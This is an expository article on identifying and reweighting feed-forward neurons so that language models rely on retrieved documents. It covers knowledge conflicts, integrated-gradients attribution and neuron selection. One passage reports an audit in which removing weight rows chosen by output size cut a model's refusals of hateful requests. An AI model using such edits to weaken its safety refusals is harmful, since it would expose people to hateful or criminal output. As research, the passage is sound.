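# Identifying and reweighting context-sensitive neurons to steer language models toward retrieved evidence

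## How a model's memory and its retrieved documents compete

Language models sometimes answer from memory even when the prompt contains newer information. *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with LLaMA-2-7B. After being told that, as of 2023, India had passed China as the most populous country, the model still answered "China" when asked which country is the most populous in the world.

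That answer came from the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. The sentence about India was *contextual knowledge*, which is information in the prompt. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prompt supports one answer and the weights support another. Sun, Bai and Dredze note in *Task Matters* (2025) that some researchers also use the term for documents that contradict each other and for a model's memory that contradicts itself. Shi and colleagues study only conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory.

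The clash matters most in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents for a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Developers use RAG to supply recent or specialist facts, and they gain nothing from it if the model does not use the documents. Retrieval also brings in *distractors*, documents that do not support the correct answer. *SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026), which adapts the IRCAN method to RAG, retrieves five 100-word passages from Wikipedia for each question, and some of these are distractors. A model that relied more on every passage would also rely more on the distractors.

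### How often models ignore the document

LLaMA-2-7B is small and old, so its failure is a poor guide to current models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In the first arrangement, the false sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then read that a new source contradicted its answer. In a further test, on 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

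| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When given only the sentence, most of these models already follow it so often that a context-strengthening method has almost nothing to fix. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more often, sometimes with good reason. One of the false sentences was that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The subject's fame began to matter once a model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then gave way on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about well-known ones. DeepSeek V3's low figure in the middle column partly reflects hedging,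 since it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

The task matters as much as the wording. Sun and colleagues first established what each model believed, then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly (one attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party). Conflict did little harm when the model only had to extract a sentence. When GPT-5.2 had to answer a multiple-choice question from the passage alone, it still leaned on its memory, scoring about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its belief. When it had to disregard the passage and answer from memory, it leaned on the text instead, and a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

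These results seem to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's, in which every model followed the document on essentially all questions when told to use nothing else. The materials probably explain much of the gap, because a single sentence that states the answer in the form of the question is easier to follow than a strange passage that the model must interpret. Even extraction may be less reliable than Sun and colleagues found. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models did worse on extractive questions when the document contained an altered answer, six of them significantly.

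Editing neurons requires access to a model's weights, so tests on open models are the most relevant here. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, with prompts that made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about it. On average the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time, ranging from 7% for the location of a company's headquarters to 58% for a country's official language. Larger models tended to rely on memory more. Models sometimes followed the prompt because they did not know the right answer. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not say who wrote the books in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement. Rewording the question alone could change the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, so a rate is hard to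 interpret without the prompt used to measure it.

All of these conflicts are artificial. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, agrees that models often ignore context, but reports that synthetic data exaggerate the problem and that conflicts are rare in text that a search system has retrieved. Some models also have the opposite problem of relying too much on context, and making them more attentive to it would make them worse. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), when small models answered after reading a misleading passage, they repeated its planted answer 59.6% of the time and kept to the correct answer from memory only 4.3% of the time.

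### How text in the prompt reaches the answer

To strengthen a document's influence, we need to know where in the network that influence travels. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as a vector that represents the token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

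The model alternates between two types of layer. An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A *feed-forward layer*, often called an MLP, then processes each position separately.

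Attention heads can copy tokens from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a mechanism that uses two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the *induction head*, uses those records to find where the current token appeared earlier, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's probability. If a prompt contains "Poland is London" and later "Poland is", the induction head promotes "London", whether or not the statement is true. The evidence that such heads account for most learning from the prompt is causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large models.

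In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that, besides the heads that copy token by token, models have heads that copy whole words or expressions as units of meaning. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

The methods that concern us here edit the feed-forward layers. Let $x$ be the vector that such a layer reads at one position. In the original design the layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix, applies a simple function $f$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, this equals a sum:

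$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each term is one *neuron*. Its *activation* $f(x\cdot k_i)$ is a single number that depends on the input, and its output vector $v_i$ is fixed after training. The input therefore affects only how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. A common choice of $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Most current models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several, of which SwiGLU has become the usual one; PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted it, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Here the activation is the product of two numbers, each computed from $x$ with its own vector:

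$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i \underbrace{\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)}_{\text{activation}}\,v_i,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The layer now has three weight matrices, called the gate, up and down projections, which hold the vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ respectively. If $x\cdot g_i=2$ and $x\cdot u_i=3$, Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, and multiplying by 3 gives an activation of about 5.3. If $x\cdot u_i$ were $-3$ instead, the activation would be about $-5.3$ and the neuron would push the stream the opposite way, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. If $x\cdot g_i$ were strongly negative, Swish would return nearly zero and the neuron would add almost nothing. Shazeer found that gated layers predicted missing text better than plain ones of equal size, but offered no explanation for why.

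Llama-3-8B has 458,752 of these neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Kim and Park strengthen five of them.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. The vector $k_i$ is a *key* that detects a pattern in the text so far, and $v_i$ is a *value* that favours certain next tokens. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to examine the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and concerned meaning in the higher layers, where one key responded to text about television shows.

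The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the key's strongest example. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Steering a model through five neurons would require a few of them to matter far more than these results suggest.

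### The hypothesis, and a reason to doubt it

Shi and colleagues reason by analogy with "knowledge neurons", feed-forward neurons that earlier researchers had identified as those through which a model expresses a memorised fact. They speculate that other feed-forward neurons specialise in processing context. If so, strengthening those neurons should help with any document, without anyone needing to know its facts in advance. Kim and Park extend the hypothesis to retrieved documents. In both papers it starts as a conjecture, and the evidence for it has to come from the effects of editing the neurons.

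Researchers usually credit copying to attention heads, which raises doubt about the role of neurons. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that disabling a set of heads, fewer than 5% of the total, makes models fail to find facts in a long prompt and invent answers, while answers from memory change little. In *HeadMem* (2026), disabling 16 heads lowered a Llama model's score on one long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4. Wu and colleagues see feed-forward layers mainly as a store of knowledge, which would mean that these layers favour the model's memory over retrieved documents. Augenstein raises a broader doubt about neurons, because her group could remove most of those in the layers it analysed without much change in the predictions.

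Because a neuron's output vector $v_i$ is fixed, the neuron cannot add "India" for one prompt and "London" for the next. A neuron that helps with documents in general must work indirectly, perhaps by weakening memorised answers or by changing how later layers process the answer copied from the document. A neuron at the answer's position also receives information from the document only after attention heads have moved it there.

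None of this rules out the hypothesis. Attention heads might copy "India" to the answer's position, and feed-forward neurons in later layers might then affect how strongly it competes with "China". Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work on RAG errors that found a similar division, in which copying heads fail to retain the text they attended to and feed-forward layers overwrite it with memorised facts. If so, the feed-forward layers are a sensible place to intervene, although turning down the neurons that supply the memorised answer would be at least as natural as turning others up.

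Shi and colleagues, like Kim and Park, start with a *mining set* of example questions with documents. Both groups score each feed-forward neuron by how much the change in its activation when the documents are added to the prompt raises the probability of the answer the documents support. They choose a few of the neurons that score highly on many examples and call them *context-aware neurons*. They then multiply the weights of those neurons by a constant, the enhancement strength β, and test the edited model.

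## Scoring each neuron by its effect on the context-based answer

Shi and colleagues scored neurons with a technique adapted from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to memorised facts. Each example needs a question, a document and the answer the document supports.

### The steps

For the question about the most populous country, the answer to score is "India". We run the model first on the question alone and then on the document followed by the question, recording the activation of every feed-forward neuron each time. For any one neuron, $a$ is its activation in the first run and $b$ is its activation in the second.

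A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, and the two prompts differ in length, so the two values must come from corresponding positions. The paper's equations do not specify which position to use. A natural choice is the last position in each prompt, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. This is the default for GPT-style models in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source reimplementation of the earlier method.

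From here on, the document stays in the prompt. Overwrite the neuron's activation with some value $s$, let the rest of the model run as usual, and read off the probability of "India". Later layers respond to the overwritten value, so the neuron's indirect effects count as well. Written out, with $c$ for the context, $q$ for the question, $y^*$ for the correct answer and $A$ for the neuron's activation, this probability is

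$$P(s)=p(y^*\mid c,\,q,\,A=s)$$

When $s=b$, the model runs normally with the document. When $s=a$, the neuron has the value it would have had without the document, but the document is still in the prompt and still affects the model in every other way.

The last step moves $s$ gradually from $a$ to $b$ and adds up the slope of $P$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}=(b-a)\int_0^1 P'\big(a+\alpha(b-a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

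Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered, and $P'$ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this procedure, called *integrated gradients*, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each pixel of an image or word of a text contributes to a prediction. They call the starting point the *baseline*.

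In practice Shi and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over $m=20$ equal steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\approx\frac{b-a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P'\Big(a+\frac{k}{m}(b-a)\Big)$$

Each term takes one forward pass to compute the probability and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Kim and Park use the same formula and also take 20 steps, but they put several documents in the prompt.

### What the integral equals

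If only one neuron moves, the integral has a simple exact value. Substitute $s=a+\alpha(b-a)$, so that $ds=(b-a)\,d\alpha$:

$$(b-a)\int_0^1 P'\big(a+\alpha(b-a)\big)\,d\alpha=\int_a^b P'(s)\,ds=P(b)-P(a)$$

A neuron's score is the probability of the answer in an ordinary run with the document, minus the answer's probability when that neuron alone is reset to its no-document value. A score of 0.10 means that undoing the document's effect on this neuron would lower the probability of "India" by ten percentage points. The score therefore measures a causal effect, but only for one neuron on one example.

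A positive score means that the document's change to the neuron's activation helped the answer, whether the activation rose or fell. Suppose a neuron works against "India" and the document lowers its activation from 3 to 1. The score is positive because returning the activation to 3 would make "India" less likely. Raising it from 1 to 2 would also make "India" less likely, so strengthening this neuron could do harm. Yet it can have the same score as a neuron whose activation rose and helped the answer.

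### A worked example

Suppose the document raises a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 2.5, and the probability of the answer follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-2)}}$$

Then $P(2.5)=0.622$ and $P(0.5)=0.182$, so the exact score is 0.440. The 20-step sum gives about 0.444. The sum is slightly high because it uses the slope at the end of each step, and the slope rises over most of this range.

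A method that needs less computation would take the gradient once, at the final activation, and multiply it by the change in activation. The gradient at 2.5 is 0.235 and the change is 2, so the estimate is 0.470. The error is tolerable here, but this method fails where the curve is flat. The second row of the table shows the result if the document raises the activation to 8 instead.

| Activation with the document | Exact score | 20-step sum | Final gradient times change |
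|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.440 | 0.444 | 0.470 |
| 8 | 0.815 | 0.786 | 0.018 |

When the activation reaches 8, the answer is almost certain, so a small change in activation barely changes its probability. The single gradient therefore gives almost no credit to a neuron that accounts for most of that probability. The sum, however, is within 4% of the exact value.

Twenty steps is at the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output changed less smoothly. They advise checking that the scores add up to the actual change in the output, and taking more steps if the scores do not. Shi and colleagues chose 20 because earlier work had used it and it performed well in their experiments, but they do not report doing this check.

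### One neuron or a whole layer

Scoring a single neuron doesn't require gradients. The subtraction $P(b)-P(a)$ is exact and takes one extra forward pass, while the sum is approximate and takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Gradients save time only when many neurons are scored together. One backward pass gives the slope of the probability with respect to every neuron in a layer, so if all the layer's activations are changed together, the same 20 forward and backward passes score every neuron in it.

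The equations that Shi and colleagues give move one neuron at a time, but their running times suggest that the implementation almost certainly moves many at once. A layer is the most natural group. On a single A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, they scored neurons on COSE_KRE, a set of multiple-choice questions with explanations written to support a wrong option. This took under 2 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and under 18 hours for one with 13 billion. They also tested Llama-3-8B. Moving each of its 458,752 neurons separately in 20 steps would take about 9.2 million gradient computations per example, so finishing just one example in 18 hours would require more than 140 computations a second. Moving a layer at a time would take 20 computations for each of the 32 layers, or 640 per example.

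The meaning of the score then changes. Let $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ be the lists of all the layer's activations without and with the document. The score of neuron $i$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=(b_i-a_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i}\big(\mathbf a+\alpha(\mathbf b-\mathbf a)\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i\mathrm{Attr}_i=P(\mathbf b)-P(\mathbf a)$$

The second equation is a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. The scores in a layer add up to how much the answer's probability would drop if the whole layer were restored to its no-document values. Each neuron's score is now a share of that joint effect and no longer equals the effect of restoring that neuron alone.

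The one-neuron score and the layer version can differ a great deal when neurons can compensate for each other. Suppose two neurons both rise from 0 to 4, and the probability depends on their sum through the same S-shaped curve, $P=1/(1+e^{-(s_1+s_2-2)})$. With both at 4, the probability is 0.998. Restoring either one alone to 0 lowers it only to 0.881, so each has a one-neuron score of 0.117. Restoring both lowers it to 0.119, and the layer version splits that loss of 0.878 equally, giving each neuron 0.439. In this case, the layer version is better for finding neurons that carry information from the document, because it does not overlook a neuron when another does the same job.

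Scores from different layers do not add up in this way. Restoring an early layer also changes what the later layers compute, so the same loss of probability can be counted in more than one layer's total.

Researchers applied integrated gradients to hidden neurons before language models became the main subject. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defined a neuron's *conductance* as how much of the effect on the output flows through that neuron when the network's input moves in a straight line from a baseline. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden neurons, along the path their activations follow as the input moves. A question with a document and a question without one have different lengths, so there is no obvious straight line between the two inputs. Shi and colleagues avoid this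 problem by moving the activations directly.

### The two axioms

Shi and colleagues justify their choice of method with two axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues. *Sensitivity* requires that a feature receive a non-zero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and lead to different predictions. *Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with equal outputs for every input receive identical scores, even if they compute those outputs differently.

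Plain gradients violate sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at the input is zero and the only feature gets a score of 0. Integrated gradients give it a score of 1. Some other methods avoid the flat region by replacing gradients with differences over a large step, but they violate implementation invariance.

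The axioms guarantee less than Shi and colleagues claim when they write that meeting them ensures the scores "accurately reflect the importance of neurons". Their paper restates sensitivity to cover any neuron whose modification alters the prediction. This holds if one neuron changes at a time, but it can fail if a whole layer changes at once. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change in output to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path, and none to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

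Implementation invariance is also a much weaker guarantee for neurons. It was designed for input features, which equivalent networks share, but those networks can have different neurons. For example, replacing a neuron with two copies that each have half its output vector would not change the model's behavior, but each copy would get about half the original score and might drop out of the top of the ranking.

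The score is usefully invariant to rescaling. In a gated layer, doubling the vector $u_i$ and halving the output vector $v_i$ doubles the neuron's activation but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The change $b-a$ doubles and the gradient halves, so the score stays the same. Ranking by activation size would move the neuron up even though its effect on the model hasn't changed.

### The target answer

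The score is the change in the probability of a particular answer, so computing it requires knowing that answer. The answer is known for a mining set of labelled examples but not for a user's new question, so neurons that score well on the mining set have to be useful for other questions too. A high score on one example is weak evidence that a neuron will be, since its fixed output vector may just favour that example's answer.

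Because the score is a difference in probability, a neuron that raises the answer's probability from 40% to 50% scores 0.10, while one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.1% scores only 0.0009, although it makes the answer ten times as likely. The largest scores come from examples where the model's probability is split between answers, and examples where it most strongly favors its memorized answer may produce very small ones. This matters when comparing scores across examples, but much less when only ranking neurons within each example.

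Many answers also consist of several tokens. In the multiple-choice tests that Shi and colleagues ran, the answer is a single letter, so the problem hardly arises. Kim and Park score neurons on HotpotQA, where answers are often names or phrases, but their formula refers only to the probability of the answer. One could multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, or use only the first token. The *knowledge neurons* code computes integrated gradients once for each token of the answer and takes the mean. This gives every token equal weight, even those that are easy to guess. Once a model has written "Shamshi-", for example, it can predict "Adad" with little help from the document. If the document matters only for the first of four tokens, the mean is a quarter of the first token's score. Averaging can therefore narrow the gap between a neuron that helps to choose the right name and one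 that only helps to complete familiar names.

### The baseline

The score measures the effect of context because it starts from the question-only activation instead of from zero. In the worked example, a baseline of zero would give a score of $P(2.5)-P(0)=0.503$. The extra 0.063 would come from activation that the neuron already had without the document. Neurons that support the answer regardless of the document could then rank highly.

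The question-only baseline still removes more than the document's facts. Kim and Park always tell the model to answer as briefly as possible, but when they provide documents, they also tell it to extract relevant information from them. The difference in a neuron's activation therefore includes any response to the extraction instruction, to the labels "Background" and "Document 1", and to the length of the prompt. A neuron that detects the format of a retrieval prompt could score well without distinguishing a useful document from a useless one. A baseline prompt with the same instructions and an unrelated document would remove much of this, but it would measure only the effect of having the right document instead of the wrong one.

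Some direct evidence that the baseline matters comes from a different part of a RAG system. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to explain which words lead a search model to choose a document. They compared several baselines on 200 examples, and replacing ordinary words with the model's token for unknown words worked significantly better than the alternatives. They scored the search model's input words, so the result does not settle which baseline is best for feed-forward neurons.

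### How reliable the rankings are

Shi and colleagues checked whether their scores depend on the wording of the prompt. They scored neurons in Gemma-2B-it and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on COSE_KRE, using two prompts that differed only in the words leading up to the answer, such as "The correct answer is" and "Answer:". More than half of the top 300 neurons were the same for both prompts. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 300 from several hundred thousand neurons would usually share none. However, a trivial change of wording may still replace a large minority of the top neurons.

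In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a causal audit, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (July 2026) found that a stable ranking can still be wrong. They compared several ways of ranking parts of a model by zeroing the low-ranked or high-ranked parts and measuring the damage. They call these parts neurons, but each is one row of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. Zeroing a row of the gate or up projection does silence one neuron in the sense used here.

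Two of the rankings used attribution, one through integrated gradients with 16 steps and the other through *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. A consensus ranking combined the two. Simpler rankings ordered rows by the size of their weights, by the average size of their output, or by Wanda, which combines weight and input size. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm.

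The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The middle column gives the correlation between rankings based on 8 texts and on 128 texts, where 1 means identical order. The last column gives the model's *perplexity* after the bottom 30% of rows are removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
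| Average output size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus of the two | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings did by far the most damage because they consistently put essential rows at the bottom. Attribution did far better than weight size at this level of removal on all five models tested. But even the best ranking, the consensus ranking, left the model badly weakened. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight standard tasks with it, compared with about 28% with the simpler rankings, which is the level of random guessing.

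Eswar and colleagues then tested whether the methods could find the rows behind one specific behaviour, looking for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the rows that either attribution method selected raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests from less than half to between 82% and 95%. The choice of rows within a layer mattered, since removing the LRP selection produced 81% refusals on hateful requests, while removing equal numbers of random rows from the same layers produced 27% on average. Removing rows selected by output size cut refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

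The two attribution methods succeeded with largely different rows. In every model and for every type of harmful request, only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method placed in its top 1% appeared in both lists, compared with about 0.5% expected for two random lists. In the language-modelling test, where each method marked 30% of the rows, the overlap was roughly 65%. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method produced more in about half of the comparisons. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce the behaviour, and that a successful edit does not identify a unique mechanism.

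The overlap could be higher for context-aware neurons, because these methods strengthen neurons involved in using a document instead of removing rows involved in refusal. But Shi and colleagues strengthen at most 16 neurons and Kim and Park strengthen five, all from the very top of the ranking, where the two attribution methods agreed least. If context use is as redundant as refusal, another sound scoring method could pick almost entirely different neurons and work just as well.

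## Choosing a small set of neurons from the scores

Scoring produces a separate ranking of neurons for each example in the mining set. Researchers edit the model's weights only once, and that edit must work for every question, so they need to merge the rankings into one short list.

### Counting how often a neuron ranks highly

For each example, Shi and colleagues discard neurons that score below a threshold of 10% and list the 20 highest-scoring neurons that remain. They then count how many lists each neuron appears on and strengthen the neurons with the highest counts. A neuron on 200 lists therefore ranks above one on 15, even if the second neuron has the top score on all 15. Counting this way helps remove neurons that merely favour one answer, such as "India", because they score well on few questions.

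Counting offers less protection when many examples share an answer. ECARE_KRE, one of the multiple-choice sets that Shi and colleagues use, asks about causes and effects and has only two options per question. A neuron that just promotes the letter "B" could therefore appear on about half of the lists.

The paper uses $t$ for both the 10% threshold and the number of neurons kept at the end. It later calls the number of neurons $h$, and Shi and colleagues also refer to the "top h neurons" in their slides. They tried values of $h$ from 1 to 16, chose the best on half of each dataset, and tested on the other half.

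The paper also doesn't specify what the 10% is a percentage of. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* set its threshold at 0.2 times the highest score on each prompt, so Shi and colleagues probably mean a tenth of the highest score. In that case the threshold changes the selection only when fewer than 20 neurons reach it. If they mean the top 10% of neurons, the threshold has no effect, because the top 20 of several hundred thousand neurons are always in the top 10%.

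The earlier method selected neurons shared by several wordings of the same fact, adjusting the required proportion of wordings until it averaged two to five neurons per fact. Shi and colleagues select neurons shared by different questions, which better tests whether a neuron is useful in general.

A control experiment tested whether the choice of neurons matters by strengthening the same number of random neurons. Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy stayed close to that of the unedited model. With LLaMA-2-7B and β fixed at 7, accuracy on MemoTrap, a test that asks for unfamiliar endings to familiar proverbs, first rose and then fell as more of the chosen neurons were strengthened.

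### Neurons that respond to any document

A neuron that responds to any document, whatever its content, can appear on many lists. This may do little harm in Shi and colleagues' tests, where each prompt has a single context that supports the target answer. In a RAG prompt, however, strengthening such a neuron could also increase the influence of distractors, so Kim and Park argue that high attribution alone is not enough to select a neuron.

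*Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Kim and Park, provides some evidence that such neurons are common. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied the scoring method to each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question and kept those that appeared most often. This gave 7,380 candidates for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones. The two sets shared 6,240 neurons, so about 85% of those that seemed important for using a relevant document also ranked highly with an irrelevant one.

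The overlap may exaggerate the problem. Both lists came from the same questions, so neurons that favour particular answers or respond to the prompt's format could easily appear on both. Still, a high score with a useful document is weak evidence that a neuron distinguishes useful documents from useless ones. Lee and colleagues removed the shared neurons from both lists and used the resulting groups to decide which parts of the model to train further.

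### Adding a test of variability

Kim and Park solve this by also requiring a neuron's score to vary between examples. Their mining set is the first 100 training examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each prompt contains eight distractors and two documents that support the answer.

For each neuron on example $t$, they compare its attribution score with its average over the previous $W$ examples, where $W=3$:

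$$V^{(t)}=\left|\mathrm{Attr}^{(t)}-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{m=t-W}^{t-1}\mathrm{Attr}^{(m)}\right|$$

A neuron that scores 0.05 on four examples in a row has a variability of 0 on the fourth. One that scores 0, 0.02, 0.01 and then 0.06 has a variability of 0.05.

They then make two lists of 50 neurons for each example, one with the highest attribution and one with the highest variability. Both lists exclude neurons with negative attribution. Neurons that appear on both lists are selected for that example. The final set is the five of Llama-3-8B's 458,752 neurons that are selected most often across the 100 examples.

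When a neuron's score is near zero on some examples and high on others, its variability is almost as large as its attribution, so it tends to make both lists. A neuron with a steady high score does not make the variability list. The rule therefore favours neurons that contribute heavily on many examples, but not all.

Variability only indirectly measures what Kim and Park want. Every mining prompt has two supporting documents and eight distractors, so variability shows how much a neuron's contribution differs between questions, not how differently the neuron responds to useful and useless documents. A neuron that helps only when the answer is a date would vary a lot, while an ideal neuron that helped the model use the supporting documents equally well on every question would not vary at all.

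### Does variability help?

Kim and Park tested each criterion separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, strengthening five neurons each time. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer on Natural Questions (NQ), SciQ, and HotpotQA. NQ consists of real Google queries, and SciQ consists of science exam questions. The random row is the average of five random selections.

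| Neurons strengthened | NQ | SciQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.81 | 54.10 | 46.55 |
| Random | 62.70 | 53.96 | 46.57 |
| Highest attribution | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
| Highest variability | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Both criteria | 66.44 | 57.10 | 52.27 |

Using both criteria beat attribution alone by 1.8 to 3 points. Attribution alone produced about half of the total gain on NQ and nearly two-thirds on HotpotQA, but none on SciQ.

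The variability score depends on the order of the examples, as Kim and Park acknowledge. Suppose a neuron scores 0.06 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. If the two values alternate, its variability is 0.04 whenever its score is high. If all the high scores are consecutive, its variability starts at 0.06 and falls to 0 by the fourth high score. Shuffling the mining set could therefore change which neurons the rule selects.

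Kim and Park compared their measure with the variance, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation of each neuron's scores. All three did worse, and Kim and Park conclude that the running average gives a better signal. But the three alternatives both ignore the order of the examples and give each neuron one value for the whole mining set, while the original measure gives it a new value on each example. A fairer test would compare each score with the neuron's average over all 100 examples. That would remove the effect of order and still give a value for each example, but Kim and Park do not report trying it. The previous three questions are not obviously a better standard of comparison than all 100.

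### How much depends on one or two neurons

Kim and Park also varied several other settings, and many of them gave the same scores.

| Selection method | NQ | SciQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 66.44 | 57.10 | 52.27 |
| Lists of 20 neurons | 66.55 | 57.90 | 52.46 |
| 500 mining examples | 66.94 | 57.50 | 52.63 |
| Attribution only | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
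| 1,000 mining examples | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.28 |
| Variability only | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Variance or standard deviation | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Lists of 80 neurons | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |

Settings whose accuracy matches to two decimal places on three datasets probably selected the same five neurons, since two different edits are unlikely to score identically. Kim and Park confirm this for variance and standard deviation. If it also holds for the middle group, using 1,000 examples selects the same neurons as using attribution alone. Kim and Park report that the 1,000-example set shares three of its five neurons with the default set, so in that case the whole benefit of adding variability would come from replacing two neurons.

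The test of the window $W$ supports the same conclusion. Changing $W$ from 3 to 10 replaced at most one neuron, yet accuracy fell on all three datasets. Strengthening 15 neurons instead of five gave accuracies of 66.02, 57.70 and 52.09, so the next ten neurons in the ranking made little difference.

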